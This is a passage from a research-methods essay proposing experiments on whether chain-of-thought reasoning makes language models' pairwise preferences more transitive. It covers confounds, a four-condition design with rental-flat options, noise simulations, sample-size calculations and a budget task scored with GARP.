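If earlier questions stay in the conversation, a model can make its answers consistent without having any preference. Suppose it chooses at random between A and B, then between B and C. When it compares A and C, it checks its earlier answers and, if they imply a ranking, follows it. Its choices will never form a cycle, even though they are arbitrary. If the model checks its earlier answers only when it reasons, reasoning will appear to create a coherent ranking. If it checks them with reasoning on or off, neither condition will produce cycles, so reasoning can't reduce them.

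A model may also repeat its previous action out of habit. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) accounts for this tendency when inferring preferences from games with several rounds, to avoid mistaking habit for preference. Longer conversations can also confuse a model, which may have happened when the small models in the budget experiments answered 25 questions in a single prompt.

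Separate conversations avoid all of this. They also make the test harder than many real uses, where a model can see its earlier choices, so a second version that keeps the history would be useful as long as the researchers analyse it separately.

### Recognising a textbook experiment

A model that recognises a well-known experiment may give the answer it has learned is rational. Reasoning gives it more opportunity to do this, for example by writing that the question looks like a test of transitivity. Reasoning would then improve consistency more in the experiment than in ordinary use. But a model could also recall how people typically answer and reproduce their mistakes, which would make reasoning look harmful.

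Zhou and colleagues checked for memorised answers by changing names and numbers in three popular tests. In one puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the model must work out when it covered half. They changed 48 to 24. Of eight models, three scored the same on the altered questions, four scored slightly lower and one scored higher. All the scores are consistent with a test of 17 questions, so each of the four lower scores would mean one fewer correct answer.

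This is good evidence that most of these models weren't reciting memorised answers, but a model that has learned the lily-pad puzzle will still recognise it with a different number. The check also included no reasoning models. Researchers testing for cycles should write new options for the test and search the chains of thought for mentions of experiments, consistency or transitivity.

### A change in the preferred option

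Reasoning can change what a model prefers without making it more or less consistent. When GPT-4 explained its decisions in the 2023 experiment, it became more willing to wait for a larger reward. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, a reasoning prompt lowered the estimated risk aversion of two small models and raised that of two others.

Their estimates assume that a portfolio with average return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, is worth

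μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 with the reasoning prompt. Take a safer portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one with 12% and 26%. With the first value of β, the safer portfolio is worth about 2 more. With the second, the riskier one is worth about 0.7 more. The model's preferred option changes, but both values of β give a complete ranking of all portfolios, with no cycles.

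A change like this can still affect the number of cycles through noise. In the example, the gap between the two portfolios shrinks from 2 to 0.7, so random errors would become more common if the noise stayed the same. Similarly, a model that always takes the immediate payment has no close decisions to get wrong. If reasoning makes it weigh the delay against the reward, some decisions become close and cycles may appear. Reasoning would then raise the cycle rate even though the model was considering more of the relevant factors. If reasoning instead widened the gap in value between the options, the rate would fall.

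### Four conditions for one model

A clean test would use one model whose reasoning researchers can actually turn off, and they should confirm that it is off by counting tokens. The questions, temperature and rules for reading answers would be the same with reasoning on and off. Each question would have its own conversation.

The options could be invented flats that differ in rent, size and commute, with no flat better than another in every respect. Each pair would appear ten times in each order, with randomly chosen labels, for 20 answers per pair. The test needs four conditions, because comparing answers with and without reasoning can't show why a difference arises.

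| Condition | What comes before the answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Nothing | The model's immediate choices |
| Reasoning | The model's own chain of thought | The total effect of reasoning |
| Irrelevant text | Text on another subject, as long as the chain of thought | Whether extra text alone has an effect |
| Stated criterion | Nothing, but every question names the same criterion | Whether using one criterion is enough |

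For the irrelevant text, researchers could insert a chain of thought that the same model wrote about an unrelated question, matched for length. They need to be able to insert text before the model's answer, which is easiest with an open model. If irrelevant text removes as many cycles as real reasoning, the content of the reasoning probably isn't what helps.

The stated criterion should require some judgment, such as which flat would best suit someone who works from home. "Choose the lowest rent" would be too easy, because the model could copy the ranking from the numbers. Researchers could run a small pilot with reasoning on and use the criterion the model applies most often. Similar results in the two conditions would suggest that reasoning works by recalling one rule. Many more cycles with reasoning would suggest that the model switches criteria.

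The criterion condition necessarily changes the question by a sentence. Repeating part of the experiment with a second wording of all the questions would show how much difference wording alone makes.

### Comparing cycles with noise

The main measure would be the number of cycles among majority answers, but some of these will still come from chance. Suppose a model usually prefers A to B and B to C, and picks C over A in 11 of 20 answers. This is a cycle, but a model with no preference between A and C would pick C at least that often 41% of the time. If the model picks C in 18 of 20 answers, that probability falls to 0.02%, so chance is a very poor explanation.

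Researchers can account for this with a simulation like that of Chawla and colleagues. It would use the measured choice probabilities but count cycles among majority answers. Researchers should run it separately for each condition, since reasoning may change both the ranking and the noise.

The most informative result is how many more cycles the model produces than the simulation does. If reasoning lowers both counts equally, it has made the answers more repeatable or moved the options further apart. If it reduces the difference, it has removed contradictions that a single noisy ranking can't explain.

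### How many triples are needed

The sample has to be large because cycles are often rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent triples. For a fall from 5% to 3%, this is 7.84 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500. A fall from 1% to 0.6% is the same proportional improvement but needs about 7,800.

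Triples that share a pair are not independent. If an otherwise consistent model reverses its answer about the best and worst of seven options, that one reversal creates five cycles. Forty-three sets of seven options contain 1,505 triples, but if the correlation between triples in the same set averages 0.05, they provide only as much information as about 560 independent triples.

Researchers can avoid shared pairs by choosing the triples carefully. Seven options have 21 pairs, and it is possible to pick seven triples that use each pair exactly once:

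123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356.

With this arrangement, 215 sets of seven options give 1,505 triples. The triples still share options, so one confusing option could affect three of them. Using new options for every triple would remove this problem too, but would require writing about 4,500 descriptions instead of 1,505.

Using the same triples in every condition could reduce the number needed. If every triple that is cyclic with reasoning is also cyclic without it, about 390 triples are enough to detect the fall from 5% to 3%. If reasoning removes some cycles and creates others at random, the number needed rises back to about 1,500, so 1,500 remains the safer target.

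With 1,500 triples, three pairs per triple, 20 answers per pair and four conditions, the experiment would take 360,000 calls, fewer than Ajayi and colleagues made for each model and setting.

### A budget task that leaves room to improve

The same four conditions could apply to a budget task, as long as it is harder than the ones on which recent models score close to 1. To make it harder, the researchers could use three goods and give prices in points per dollar, the wording that lowered GPT-3.5's scores. They could adjust the difficulty in a pilot until the model, without reasoning, satisfies GARP in about half of its runs. Each run would have 25 rounds, again in separate conversations, with the goods listed in varying order.

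Here the independent unit is a whole run, because GARP compares rounds with each other. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of runs that satisfy GARP would take about 385 runs (9,625 calls) per condition. Repeating the same budgets in some runs would show how much the allocations vary by chance. For the criterion condition, the prompt could include an instruction to spend an equal share of the budget on each good.

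Reasoning could raise the pass rate by leading the model to one simple rule, so the researchers should also record how the model's allocations respond to prices. In the reasoning condition, they could compare each purchase with the plan the model wrote. Violations come from arithmetic errors if the plan stays the same but the purchases don't match it, and from switching rules if the purchases match a plan that changes from round to round.
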